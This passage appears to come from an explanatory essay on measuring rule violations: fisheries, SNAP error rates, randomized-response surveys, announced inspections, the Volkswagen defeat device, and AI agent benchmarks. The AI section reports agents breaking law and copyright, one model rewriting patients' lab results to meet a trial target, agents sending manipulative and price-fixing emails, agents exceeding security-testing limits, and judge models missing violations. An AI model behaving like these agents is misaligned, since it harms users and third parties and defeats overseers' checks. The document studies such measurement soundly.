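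The regulator's stated priorities seem to have mattered as much as the cameras. It had told the gillnet crews that its main concern was dolphins and sea lions. Six months after the cameras went in, it told them it would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish. Reports of seals, sea lions and dolphins rose more than tenfold, while reported discards of non-target fish did not rise significantly. In Palau, a pilot project fitted cameras but did not use the footage to audit logbooks or give crews feedback. Researchers found no significant difference between the logbooks of boats with and without cameras.

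Comparing logbooks with an independent record of the same fishing avoids the before-and-after problem. Emery and colleagues cite a study of an Australian sardine fishery in which crews reported only 3.6% of the dolphin encirclements that observers recorded, and 1.9% of the deaths. In a later government evaluation, *Evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues found that footage and logbooks agreed well on fish that crews kept, but less well on fish they threw back. Agreement varied widely between boats, so a single correction factor for the fleet would be wrong for many of them.

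### Why reports can rise as compliance improves

A firm that cares only about money will disclose a violation if

penalty after disclosure < chance of discovery × penalty if discovered

Suppose a firm pays $10,000 if it reports its own violation and $50,000 if it doesn't and is caught. Reporting lowers the firm's expected penalty only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. When inspectors become more active, some firms stop violating and others start reporting their violations.

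Eric Helland's 1998 study *The Enforcement of Pollution Control Laws* found that inspections that detect violations encourage plants to report their own. Self-reports can therefore rise while violations fall. Suppose that 1,000 firms are in violation and 10% of them report it, so the regulator receives 100 reports. After it steps up inspections, 800 firms are in violation and 25% of them report it, so it receives 200 reports.

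Reports can also rise because firms get better at finding their own violations. A plant that has 50 leaks a year and notices 10 of them will report 10. If it installs sensors, repairs leaks sooner and has only 30 leaks the next year, it may notice and report 24.

To interpret a change in reports, a regulator has to know what share of violations firms report. Random inspections can help estimate that share. If inspectors find 40 violating firms and 10 of them had already reported the violation, the reporting share is about 25%, and 200 reports imply about 800 violators. This is capture–recapture with firms' reports in place of a second inspection, so the estimated number of violators will probably be too low if some violations are hard for both firms and inspectors to notice.

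### Food stamps: agencies that check their own work

Government agencies also report on themselves. In the US food-stamp program, SNAP, state agencies decide which households qualify and how much they receive. They also review a sample of their own decisions, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses the results to calculate a payment error rate. States with low error rates could earn bonuses, so the reviewers worked for agencies that could benefit from missed errors.

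The national SNAP error rate fell from 5.01% in 2008 to 3.66% in fiscal 2014, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*. By then the inspector general was auditing the process in eight states. The resulting report, USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), examined the rates for fiscal 2011 and 2012. States had hired consultants and set up error review committees to reduce the errors reviewers had found instead of improving the original decisions. The inspector general also found that state reviewers treated cases with errors inconsistently and that federal oversight was inadequate. Gil Harden, the assistant inspector general for audit, told the Senate that nobody could have confidence in the reported rate, which tended to be too low.

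A committee that reopens only the cases with recorded errors will bias the error rate downward, even if it is honest. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases and record errors in 60. Ten of those are false alarms, but the reviewers also missed errors in 10 other cases, so the 6% rate is correct. The committee clears the 10 false alarms but doesn't reopen the 940 cases that passed, so the rate drops to 5%. If the committee also dismisses 15 real errors, the rate drops to 3.5%.

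The official rate measures dollars and ignores small errors, which gives reviewers another way to lower it. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* gives the threshold for fiscal 2017 as $38. A reviewer who recalculated a $40 error as $37 would remove it from the rate.

Agri-Pulse reports that eight states had SNAP payment error rates of 1.16% or lower in 2014, and that seven of them had been clients of the same consulting firm. A USDA review later found problems in all eight, and found that Alaska had destroyed records. This is weak evidence that the lowest rates were the least reliable, because problems were so common. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* records data quality problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, so eight agencies picked at random would all have had problems about 13% of the time.

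USDA could validate the data from only 11 states for fiscal 2015, so it published rates only for those states. It published no national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. In a memo, *SNAP QC Update*, USDA's Food and Nutrition Service acknowledged "unacceptable bias" and said that some states would get an assigned error rate to correct for it, which it expected to raise the 2015 figure. Federal reviewers also got access to another database, so they could check household incomes without relying on the state's file.

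The USDA Office of Inspector General suggested going further by having federal staff or a third party, rather than the states, review the cases if the benefits justified the cost. This would remove the states' direct influence over the rate, but it would not recover the true rates for earlier years, so nobody can say how much of the fall from 5.01% to 3.66% was real.

### What people admit in surveys

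Researchers can test a survey by asking people about violations that the authorities have already caught them committing. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues summarise several such tests in the Netherlands in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*. Only about 10% of people caught evading vehicle tax admitted it by telephone. In face-to-face interviews, 30% of people found guilty of evading income tax admitted ever having done so. In a survey of people caught for benefit fraud, 57% of respondents admitted it, but 87% of the people approached did not respond.

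Some people who deny a violation may believe they did nothing wrong. Someone who reported a new job to the benefits office a few weeks late may not think of that as fraud, although officials do.

A survey might still be useful if the people who admitted evasion were the most likely to have evaded. *The consequences of different strategies for measuring tax evasion behavior* (Elffers, Weigel and Hessing, 1987) compared three measures for the same Dutch taxpayers: their own accounts, tax officers' classifications, and whether they evaded tax in an experiment. According to Kirchler, none of the three correlated with the others.

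The official records may be part of the problem. In a later Dutch study, independent tax officers who judged the same returns agreed only about half the time. Self-reports can't correlate strongly with official classifications if officers disagree that often. The records also miss clever evaders and include people who were careless but honest. Kirchler does cite an American study that found a low but positive correlation between self-reports and official records, and a Dutch study of unemployment benefit fraud in which the two matched better than they do for tax.

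The mismatch between self-reports and official records also affects research on why people evade. In related work by the same Dutch group, attitudes and social norms correlated with self-reported evasion but not with official records, while broader personality measures correlated only with the records. A study that relies on self-reports may therefore explain why people admit to evasion rather than why they evade.

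### Randomized response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed making it safer for people to answer honestly by adding chance to their answers. In one version, which van der Heijden and colleagues tested, each respondent secretly rolls two dice. Those who roll a total of 2, 3 or 4 must answer "yes" whatever the truth, those who roll 11 or 12 must answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. An interviewer who hears "yes" can't tell whether the respondent is admitting a violation or giving the answer the dice required.

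The chance of a forced "yes" is 1/6, and the chance of having to answer truthfully is 3/4. If π is the share of people who broke the rule,

P(yes) = 1/6 + (3/4)π

π = (P(yes) − 1/6) / (3/4)

Suppose 1,200 people take part and 380 say "yes". The dice should have forced about 200 of those answers. The other 180 came from the roughly 900 people who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 180/900, or 20%. About 160 of the 380 people who said "yes" did not break the rule, so a "yes" does not reveal that a particular person broke it.

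This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 11/12 and a specificity of 5/6, both set by the dice. In this example, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so the survey needs 2.4 times as many people for the same precision.

The method underestimates violations if people answer "no" regardless of what they roll. If a quarter of the respondents do this, only 285 say "yes", and the estimate falls from 20% to 9.4%. Even innocent people have a reason to do it, because saying "yes" when the dice require it can feel like a false confession.

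A version of randomized response that Kuk proposed in 1990 lets respondents answer without saying "yes" or "no". Respondents draw a card from each of two stacks, one with 80% red cards and the other with 20%. They name the colour of the first card if their true answer is "yes" and of the second if it is "no".

Van der Heijden and colleagues tried both versions on people in three Dutch cities who had received a penalty for benefit fraud. The interviewers didn't know about the penalties, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out about them. Since everyone in the table below had committed fraud, a perfect method would give 100%.

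| Method | People | Estimated share admitting fraud | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 99 | 25% | 4.4 points |
| Typing answers into a computer | 47 | 19% | 5.8 points |
| Dice | 96 | 43% | 6.8 points |
| Cards | 105 | 49% | 8.2 points |

The researchers assigned people to methods at random, but those who struggled with the computer, dice or cards could switch to the direct question. More than a fifth of the computer group did so, which makes that group's low figure hard to interpret.

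Randomized response seems to have roughly doubled the share of honest answers, while still missing about half of the fraud. But confused respondents could have produced similar numbers. The formula would have given 44% if everyone had ignored the dice and said "yes" or "no" at random, and 50% if everyone had named card colours at random. Interviewers thought that about a fifth of respondents found the procedures hard to understand. It is unlikely that everyone answered at random, but a test on guilty people alone can't separate honest admissions from random answers.

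Random answers matter more in an ordinary survey, where most people are innocent, because they create *false positives*. The problem affects a popular variant called the crosswise model. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one whose answer has a known probability, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in the first three months of the year (about 25%). Respondents say only whether their two answers are the same or different:

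P(different) = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π)

π = (P(different) − 0.25) / 0.5

Suppose nobody has broken the rule, but 10% of respondents answer at random instead of following the instructions. Then 27.5% say "different", and the estimated violation rate is 5%. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) tested for this error by asking about traits that almost nobody has, such as having received a donated organ, and found that the most widely used form of the crosswise model produced a substantial number of false positives. If a method can make innocent people appear guilty, finding more violations doesn't show that it is more accurate, though researchers had often assumed it did.

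Van der Heijden and colleagues checked for this problem in a follow-up survey of the Dutch public by including questions with known or predictable answers. The cards gave almost the same share of car owners as direct questioning (68% and 67%), and their estimate of the share with a personal loan, 30%, matched the national credit register. The estimated share voting for two far-right parties, which had almost no support, was 0%. If 10% of respondents had been naming colours at random, it should have been about 5%. The estimate for benefit fraud was 20% with the cards and 3% with direct questioning, though the card group had only 90 people, so the standard error of the card estimate is about 8 points.

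## Compliance when an inspection is expected

The methods so far assume that a firm's compliance doesn't depend on whether it expects an inspection. But people can correct many violations in minutes and resume them just as fast. A cook who knows an inspector is coming can wash their hands and put the chicken back in the fridge. If firms can tell when an inspection is coming, an agency measures only how they behave when they expect one, even if it picks firms at random and never misses a violation.

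Call the time when a firm expects a check "watched" and the rest "unwatched", and write w for the watched share. Then

overall violation rate = w × rate when watched + (1 − w) × rate when unwatched

Suppose a city's restaurants store food at unsafe temperatures on 2% of the days when they expect an inspector and on 30% of other days. The city picks restaurants at random, tells each one when it will visit, and detects every violation. It will publish a violation rate of about 2%, no matter how many restaurants it visits.

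| Watched days | Published rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 2% | 29.9% |
| 1 in 6 | 2% | 25.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 16% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

Because only one day in 250 is watched, the overall noncompliance rate is almost exactly the rate on unwatched days, which the city has never observed. The city's inspections alone are consistent with an overall rate anywhere from nearly zero to 99.6%.

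The gap also depends on what a firm can fix before the inspection. A day's notice is enough to clean a kitchen but not to replace the plumbing.

### Restaurants in Los Angeles and Las Vegas

Los Angeles County doesn't announce its restaurant inspections, but many food businesses share a site, such as a hotel, food court or grocery store. When an inspector visits several of them in one day, the first may warn the others. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) uses this to study the effect of warning. Across 9,545 inspections of 1,913 establishments, it compares each establishment's results on days when it was the only one inspected at its site with its results on days when several were inspected.

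On days with a single inspection, inspectors cited the same establishment for 7.75% more violations (about 3.87 instead of 3.59) and 16.3% more of the most serious ones. This comparison would be misleading if inspectors made single visits to places that were getting worse, but controlling for each establishment's previous score made little difference to the results.

The true effect of warning is probably larger, because the first establishment inspected on a busy day has no warning either, and the county's data don't show which one was first. If every busy day had two inspections, the busy-day average of 3.59 violations would combine 3.87 at the first and 3.32 at the second. A surprise inspection would then find 17% more violations than an expected one.

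Even so, the warnings hardly affected the county's overall figures. Only 9% of its inspections took place on days when the same site had several inspections. If the other 91% came as a surprise, warnings lowered the average number of violations per inspection by about 0.6%.

*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses the recorded start times of Las Vegas inspections to identify which restaurant was inspected first when an inspector visited a shared building. The main sample has 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants in casinos, malls and other shared buildings. When a restaurant was not first, its inspection began on average 84 minutes after the inspector arrived in the building.

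Restaurants received 46% more demerits (penalty points) when they were inspected first. Part of the gap arose because the restaurants that were usually inspected first were worse. Comparing each restaurant with itself and adjusting for the inspector and the time of the visit reduced the gap to 21%. For critical violations, the category most directly tied to food poisoning, the gap was 31%.

Inspector fatigue could produce the same pattern, since later inspections come later in the shift. But the effect was about the same when Makofske kept only those later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the shift.

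Makofske also separated violations that staff can fix quickly, such as poor handwashing, from those they can't, such as pests or badly installed equipment. Being inspected first raised quickly fixable violations by 18% to 26%, depending on the definition, and the others by only 5%, as we'd expect if restaurants were using the warning to tidy up. However, the 95% confidence interval for the second effect runs from about −16% to 26%, so the contrast is weaker evidence than the two estimates alone would be.

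### Inspections by appointment

The Las Vegas restaurants had an hour or two of accidental warning. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, which required an appointment. It continued to make unannounced visits to most other food businesses, which *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) uses as a comparison group.

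An inspector on a video call may see less than one on site, so Makofske began with five violations that staff had to test for on camera, using a thermometer or chemical test strips. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these by video than on earlier unannounced visits, after adjusting for changes at the comparison businesses. The number returned to its old level once unannounced visits resumed. Nearly all of the drop appeared at the first video inspection, so staff can't have learned better habits from earlier video inspections.

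The results for all violations are more troubling. According to the 2025 revision of Makofske's study, inspectors found 41% fewer violations by video than on earlier visits. On the first unannounced visit afterwards, they found 28% more than on those earlier visits. The county's records would have shown a large improvement while compliance was probably getting worse.

Makofske argues that kitchens relaxed once they no longer feared a surprise visit. The pandemic may also have strained hospitals and nursing homes more than other food businesses. But by the second unannounced visit, the severity-weighted count of violations was close to its old level, which suggests that kitchens responded to the return of surprise visits.

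Advance notice can therefore affect both terms in the formula. It lowers the violation rate while firms are being watched, and raises it at other times if firms come to rely on the notice.

### Air pollution on days when monitors run

Many US air monitors measure particle pollution only every sixth day, because staff have to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. The monitored days fall equally often on each day of the week, so they would give a representative sample if nobody reacted to the schedule.

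Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure particle pollution near monitors that run one day in six. In the areas around 1,193 of these monitors, pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day. Where a six-day monitor closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure, even though EPA's calendar still applied to other sites.

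With one monitored day in six, a gap of 1.6% means that true average pollution is about 1.3% above the monitored average. This matters most near a legal limit. The annual limit for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre, so a county that measured 14.9 would really have averaged about 15.1. (This assumes that pollution at ground level changes in proportion to the satellite reading, which covers the whole column of air.)

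The gap was also largest where the limit was a concern, exceeding 7% when a county's fine-particle level had been above 15 the previous month. It was close to zero when the air had recently been clean, so an average over all counties and months understates the gap where the readings matter most.

Zou's evidence on who caused the gap is less direct. Factories in a county would find it hard to coordinate, but local governments know the monitoring dates and face penalties if the county fails. On days when monitors were running, they were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which tend to have spare capacity and can more easily shift production to another day.

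### The Volkswagen defeat device

Restaurants and local governments have to know when an inspection is coming to prepare for it, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests automatically. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 had this software, which turned the pollution controls on fully only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

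Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's explanation of how the software detected a test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. These inputs closely tracked EPA's published test procedure. A fixed procedure makes results comparable between cars, but it also gives a manufacturer an exact description of what the software has to recognise.

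An emissions test takes up almost none of a car's life, so w is practically zero. If every car with the software passes the test but exceeds the limit on the road, the measured violation rate for these cars is 0% and the true rate is 100%. Testing more of them, choosing them at random or using a more accurate instrument would not change the measured rate.

Measuring the cars on the road would reveal the difference. Zou cites Thompson and colleagues' 2014 study of diesel cars in use as a rare case where researchers compared their own measurements with the official ones. In September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its oversight.

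A difference between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove that a manufacturer cheated. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, US law lets a car adjust its emission controls in response to conditions such as speed and temperature if the manufacturer discloses and justifies the adjustment. Protecting the engine from damage can be a valid reason. To establish a violation, investigators also need to know what the software does and why.

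### Unpredictable timing

The obvious remedy is to make inspections harder to predict, but choosing dates at random isn't always enough. If an agency visits every firm once a year on a random working day, a firm inspected in February knows it won't be inspected again before January, and one still waiting in December knows the inspector will arrive soon.

The agency could instead give every firm the same 1 in 250 chance of a visit each working day, regardless of past visits. Firms then couldn't use the date of their last visit to predict the next one. But in a given year, about 26% of firms would get two or more visits and about 37% would get none, so an agency that has to inspect every firm annually can't use this method.

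Makofske suggests sending several inspectors at once to a shared building, with each inspecting a different business. Las Vegas has occasionally done this. The approach gives more businesses a surprise inspection without a separate trip for each, though a large casino may have more kitchens than the agency has inspectors.

Random dates would be harder to arrange for air monitors. Staff need to know when to collect the filters, and Zou doubts that a schedule drawn up in advance would stay hidden from local polluters.

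Even when an inspection is a complete surprise, staff can change some of their behaviour once the inspector arrives. A cook who usually skips handwashing is likely to wash their hands with an inspector in the kitchen, but a dirty freezer will still be dirty. Unannounced visits therefore measure lasting conditions more accurately than such behaviour.

### Continuous sensors

A continuous sensor raises w to 1, so there are no unwatched days on which to pollute more. More frequent monitoring may help even if it isn't continuous. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% around monitors that ran every third day. That gap could easily be due to chance, though some of these sites also showed signs of a response. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running a particle monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day.

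Sensors still have to be on and in the right place. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors. A few missing hours can make the recorded violation rate much too low. For example, if a monitor records 95% of hours and finds pollution above the limit in 1% of them, but pollution exceeds the limit in 40% of the missing hours, the overall rate is 2.95%, almost three times the recorded rate.

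Zou's satellite data avoid this problem because local officials can't switch the satellite off. But it passes over at about 10:30 in the morning, and Zou cites studies of polluters who emit more after sunset.

A sensor also covers only what it can measure. A thermometer that records a restaurant fridge's temperature all year can't show whether the cook washes their hands. Cameras cover more, but somebody has to review the footage. On the Australian fishing boats, analysts check only about 10% of hauls. That can be enough to keep crews careful on every haul if the crews can't predict which ones analysts will check.

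### Undercover test purchases

An undercover test gives the inspected party no sign that a check is happening. US states run random checks on tobacco shops this way, using underage buyers. If the clerk can't tell the buyer from any other teenager, the result should reflect how the shop treats an unfamiliar teenager on an ordinary day.

The test is no longer undercover if shops learn to recognise it. A clerk who spots the buyer can phone other shops nearby, which would then have the same kind of warning as the restaurants inspected later in a Las Vegas casino. Changing the buyers and testing neighbouring shops simultaneously would reduce this risk.

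One purchase attempt per shop also can't show how many shops ever sell to minors. If every shop sells to one underage customer in five, about 20% of shops will fail the test. That is the right figure for the share of attempts that end in a sale, but all of the shops sometimes sell to minors.

The failure rate also doesn't show how easily teenagers can buy tobacco. Suppose one shop in ten always sells to minors and the other nine never do. Random checks find a violation rate of 10%. But teenagers soon learn which shop will serve them, and if they make 80% of their attempts there, 80% succeed. Random checks also miss sales that depend on the clerk knowing the customer, since a shop might refuse a stranger but serve a regular.

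Many rules don't involve a transaction that an undercover buyer could attempt. A test customer can find out whether a shop asks for identification, but not whether it pays its staff for overtime or reports all its cash sales.

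## How AI agents' violation rates are measured now

AI agents are in some ways easier to inspect than restaurants, because researchers can give an agent the same task a thousand times and record everything it does. Most published violation rates for agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers run on several models and score the same way. To interpret such a rate, a reader needs to know which tasks the researchers chose, who or what decided whether the agent had broken a rule, and which runs they counted.

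### Benchmarks that report a violation rate

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break European Union law when a user makes an innocent request. It used 600 variants of 60 requests in six areas, including data protection, copyright and consumer protection. An agent can carry out each request legally or illegally. A fixed rubric checks the settings the agent chooses when it first uses its software tools, and a run counts as illegal if any setting is forbidden. Seven models attempted each request ten times. The share of illegal runs ranged from 44.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 61.9% for Qwen3 14B. (The study's text gives this gap as 27.4 percentage points, but its table gives 17.2.) Adding the relevant law to the instructions made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of illegal runs.

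These rates exclude every run in which the agent never used the tool that the task required, so runs where it failed at the task or declined it are left out instead of being counted as compliant. In the area with the lowest tool use of the six, only about 30% of runs used the required tool. If half of those runs were illegal, the reported violation rate would be 50%, but only about 15% of requests would have led to an illegal action.

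*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on picking images for a web page, for merchandise such as T-shirts, or for a presentation to investors. The models chose from 200 images, half in the public domain and half copyrighted, paired to look alike. Only a copyright notice in each file's metadata distinguished them. Across 240 runs for each combination of task and prompt, average violation rates ranged from 27.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 48.6% for Llama 4 Scout.

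Because half the images were copyrighted, an agent that ignores the notices and picks at random would violate copyright 50% of the time. Llama 4 Scout's rate was almost exactly that when the prompt didn't mention copyright. Claude 4.5 Opus had a rate of about 38% with the same prompt, which is what we'd see if it obeyed the notices in 23% of runs and picked at random in the rest. The same behaviour would give a rate of 69% if 90% of the images were copyrighted, and 8% if 10% were. The researchers' choice of images therefore partly determined the violation rate.

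On the web page task, Gemini 3 Pro's violation rate fell from 39.6% to 10.0% when the prompt included a reminder to respect copyright. Hui and colleagues gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training, who chose copyrighted images 30.5% of the time. If each person made one choice, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the best model was not clearly better than people overall. With the reminder, people's rates fell to between 0% and 6.6%, depending on the task, while the models' rates were still about 10% to 25%.

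Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models on a single purchase. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended one of five toner cartridge suppliers. A state regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but these suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers combined three wordings of the regulation with four levels of enforcement and ran each combination 25 times. Another AI model read the replies to identify the chosen supplier. Across all 12 combinations, the models recommended an uncertified supplier in 10.5% to 56.5% of the runs that counted.

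Some of those recommendations broke no rule. One wording described using certified suppliers as "not mandatory", and another stated only that the state had enacted a regulation covering purchases over $1,000. When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. Gemini 3 Flash was one of the ten, but its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added a small fine and a low chance of getting caught. An average over all 12 combinations depends heavily on how many of them make the rule sound optional.

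Okamoto and colleagues excluded replies that named no supplier, up to 12.7% of runs for one model, and described the resulting compliance rates as upper bounds. The rates are upper bounds only if a reply without a recommendation counts as noncompliance. If 12 of 100 replies name no supplier and 44 of the other 88 recommend an uncertified one, then 50% of recommendations are violations, but only 44% of requests lead to a violation.

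Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested agents in 40 scenarios that put them under pressure to meet a performance target. Each scenario had two versions, one demanding the result and one only stating the target. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients to make them eligible. Four AI models judged how serious the misconduct was, and the researchers used the median score.

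Violation rates for the 12 models ranged from 0% to 62.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but these covered only 40 scenarios, so the 95% confidence interval extends to 8.8%.

| Study | Tasks | Who or what judged | Runs counted | Violation rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues | 600 variants of 60 requests | Fixed rubric | Runs that used the required tool | 44.7% to 61.9% |
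| Hui and colleagues | 3 tasks, 4 prompts | Known copyright status of each image | 240 per task and prompt | 27.6% to 48.6% |
| Okamoto and colleagues | 1 purchase, 12 versions | AI model identified the supplier | Runs that named a supplier | 10.5% to 56.5% |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | 40 scenarios, 2 versions | Four AI models | Runs without technical errors | 0% to 62.8% |

### From chosen scenarios to real use

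Researchers choose scenarios where they expect violations, much as agencies choose which firms to inspect. An agency knows roughly how many firms it did not inspect, but benchmark writers have no list of all the tasks that people give to AI agents, so they have no sampling frame to compare their scenarios with.

To get a rate for real use, an analyst would have to weight each kind of situation by how often it comes up:

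violation rate in use = sum of (share of real tasks × violation rate in that situation)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 40% of situations where doing so would help it reach its goal, and in 0.1% of others. A benchmark made up only of the first kind would give a violation rate of 40%, however common those situations are in real use. If they make up one in 200 real tasks, the rate in use is 0.3%, and if they make up one in ten, it is 4.1%. Li, Fung and colleagues state that their benchmark can't estimate the absolute rate of incidents in deployment.

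Agents may also violate rules more often in actual use than in a benchmark, because the researchers may have left out the situations that cause the most violations. In the purchasing study, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less for every model under one combination of wording and fine, an effect that a benchmark without deadlines would have missed.

Comparisons between models also depend on the mix of scenarios. Llama 4 Scout chose copyrighted images about 1.3 times as often as Claude 4.5 Opus when the prompt didn't mention copyright. When the user said not to worry about licences, the ratio rose to 3.2, because Llama's rate rose and Claude's fell.

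Researchers can depend less on chosen moments by letting agents work for a long time and examining everything they do. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, with 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They used a judge model and an automatic check against the simulator's records to look for false claims, manipulation, price-fixing and threats in all 2,583 emails that the agents sent one another in 20 simulations.

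They found such content in 12.6% of emails. Of the 79 agents, 59 (74.7%) sent at least one such email during their year, and at least one agent did so in each of the 20 simulations. Agents sent about 33 emails each on average, so if every email had an independent 12.6% chance of including such content, almost 99% of agents would have sent at least one. The observed 74.7% suggests that some agents sent much more than their share.

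The agents' instructions contained no rules of conduct, so the 12.6% isn't quite a rate of rule-breaking. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes. The researchers also chose the setting, a simulation in which agents competed for the same customers, although nobody chose the individual emails.

### What judge models miss and over-flag

A fixed rubric works well when a violation is a wrong setting or a forbidden file. For more complicated behaviour, researchers often use a judge model, an AI model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent broke a rule. Like inspectors, judge models miss violations and raise false alarms.

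*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged nothing in a batch of 100 conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Reviewers found problems with this agent that included phantom items in a customer's cart and trouble confirming orders. These are mostly faults in service rather than breaches of law, but a compliance check could fail in the same way.

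In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Its score sheet covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so it scored 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed never used these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

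A published rate of zero from this check would be nearly useless as an estimate of prevalence. The Rogan–Gladen correction would leave it at zero, because zero divided by any detection rate is zero. In an earlier batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, a detection rate of 22%, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%.

The human reviewers also missed defects. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Capture–recapture gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations (15 × 9 / 8). By that estimate, the first reviewer caught 89% of them and the second 53%. The true number is probably higher, since some defects are hard for anyone to spot.

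The judge in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) mostly made the opposite error. *ScopeBench* gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent was allowed to examine only part of a client's system. Each task asked for a secret code that was always outside the permitted part, so any agent that submitted the code had broken the limits. Submitted codes proved 227 violations in 1,440 runs. A judge model then read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331 more, mostly cases where the agent had crossed the boundary without finding the code. The combined violation rate was 38.8%.

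An expert checked 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. From this, Caldwell and colleagues estimate that the judge has a detection rate of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%, and they use both figures to adjust each model's violation rate.

For Claude Opus 4.8, the submitted codes proved violations in 9.4% of runs, and the judge flagged 22.7% of the remaining runs, for a raw total of 30.0%. Correcting for false alarms reduces the 22.7% to 14.6% and the total to 22.6%. For another model, Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged 9.3% of the remaining runs, slightly below the rate expected from false alarms alone. The correction therefore removes all 16 of the judge's findings for that model and leaves only the 4.4% of runs with a proven violation.

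The adjusted rates depend heavily on which runs the researchers use to measure the judge's errors. On an earlier set of 100 runs, the judge's specificity was only 65.4%, mainly because the set included many cases on which human experts disagreed. Using that figure would reduce the adjusted rate to zero for six of the eight models. The later audit is a better guide because it used runs from the study itself, though only one expert labelled them.

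The 100% detection rate is also uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is consistent with violations in up to about 6% of all 882 unflagged runs. At 6%, the judge would have missed about 50 runs with violations, and its detection rate would be about 82%.

These rates would be hard to interpret even if the judge made no errors. Trinity Large Thinking completed only 12.2% of the tasks when there were no limits, so its violation rate may be low partly because it could not get far enough to reach a limit. The tasks also offered no permitted way to succeed, and agents would probably break the limits less often if they had one.

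### Planting faults to test the tests

An agency can send faulty trucks through its own inspections to see how many the inspectors catch. Luong and Sanyal (2026) use the same idea in *REGATTA* to evaluate test suites for AI agents in finance, insurance and health care. They wrote 25 faults, such as telling an agent to report cash transactions above $15,000 when the required threshold is $10,000. They put these into the agents' instructions five at a time and ran 180 suites, each with 30 scenarios written by AI models. A judge model decided whether each suite had exposed each fault.

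The suites exposed 95% to 98% of missing required procedures, depending on which AI model had written the scenarios. They exposed 57% to 72% of wrong thresholds, but only 17% to 28% of weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit, so an agent with one of those weaknesses would pass most of the suites.

Each suite has 30 scenarios that could expose a fault, so the detection rate for a single scenario is far lower than for the whole suite. If a suite has a 20% chance of exposing a fault, and its scenarios are independent and equally likely to expose it, each scenario has about a 0.7% chance.

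A scenario can raise the right issue without causing the agent to fail, so reading scenarios without running them can overstate how many weaknesses they expose. For one of the AI models that wrote suites, the judge read the scenarios and predicted that they would expose 67% of the weaknesses involving hostile users, but they exposed only 20% when run.

Luong and Sanyal also checked the 125 legal requirements on their own checklist and found that 24 misstated the rule in force and another 46 had wrong or outdated citations. Seven of the 25 planted faults also misstated the rule. Errors like these can make a benchmark count a lawful action as a violation, or a violation as lawful, even if its judge is accurate.

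The detection rates may count some of the model's ordinary mistakes as exposed faults, because the researchers didn't run the suites on an agent without planted faults. They also warn that their results are not violation rates for agents in real use.

### Violations that agents mention in their reasoning

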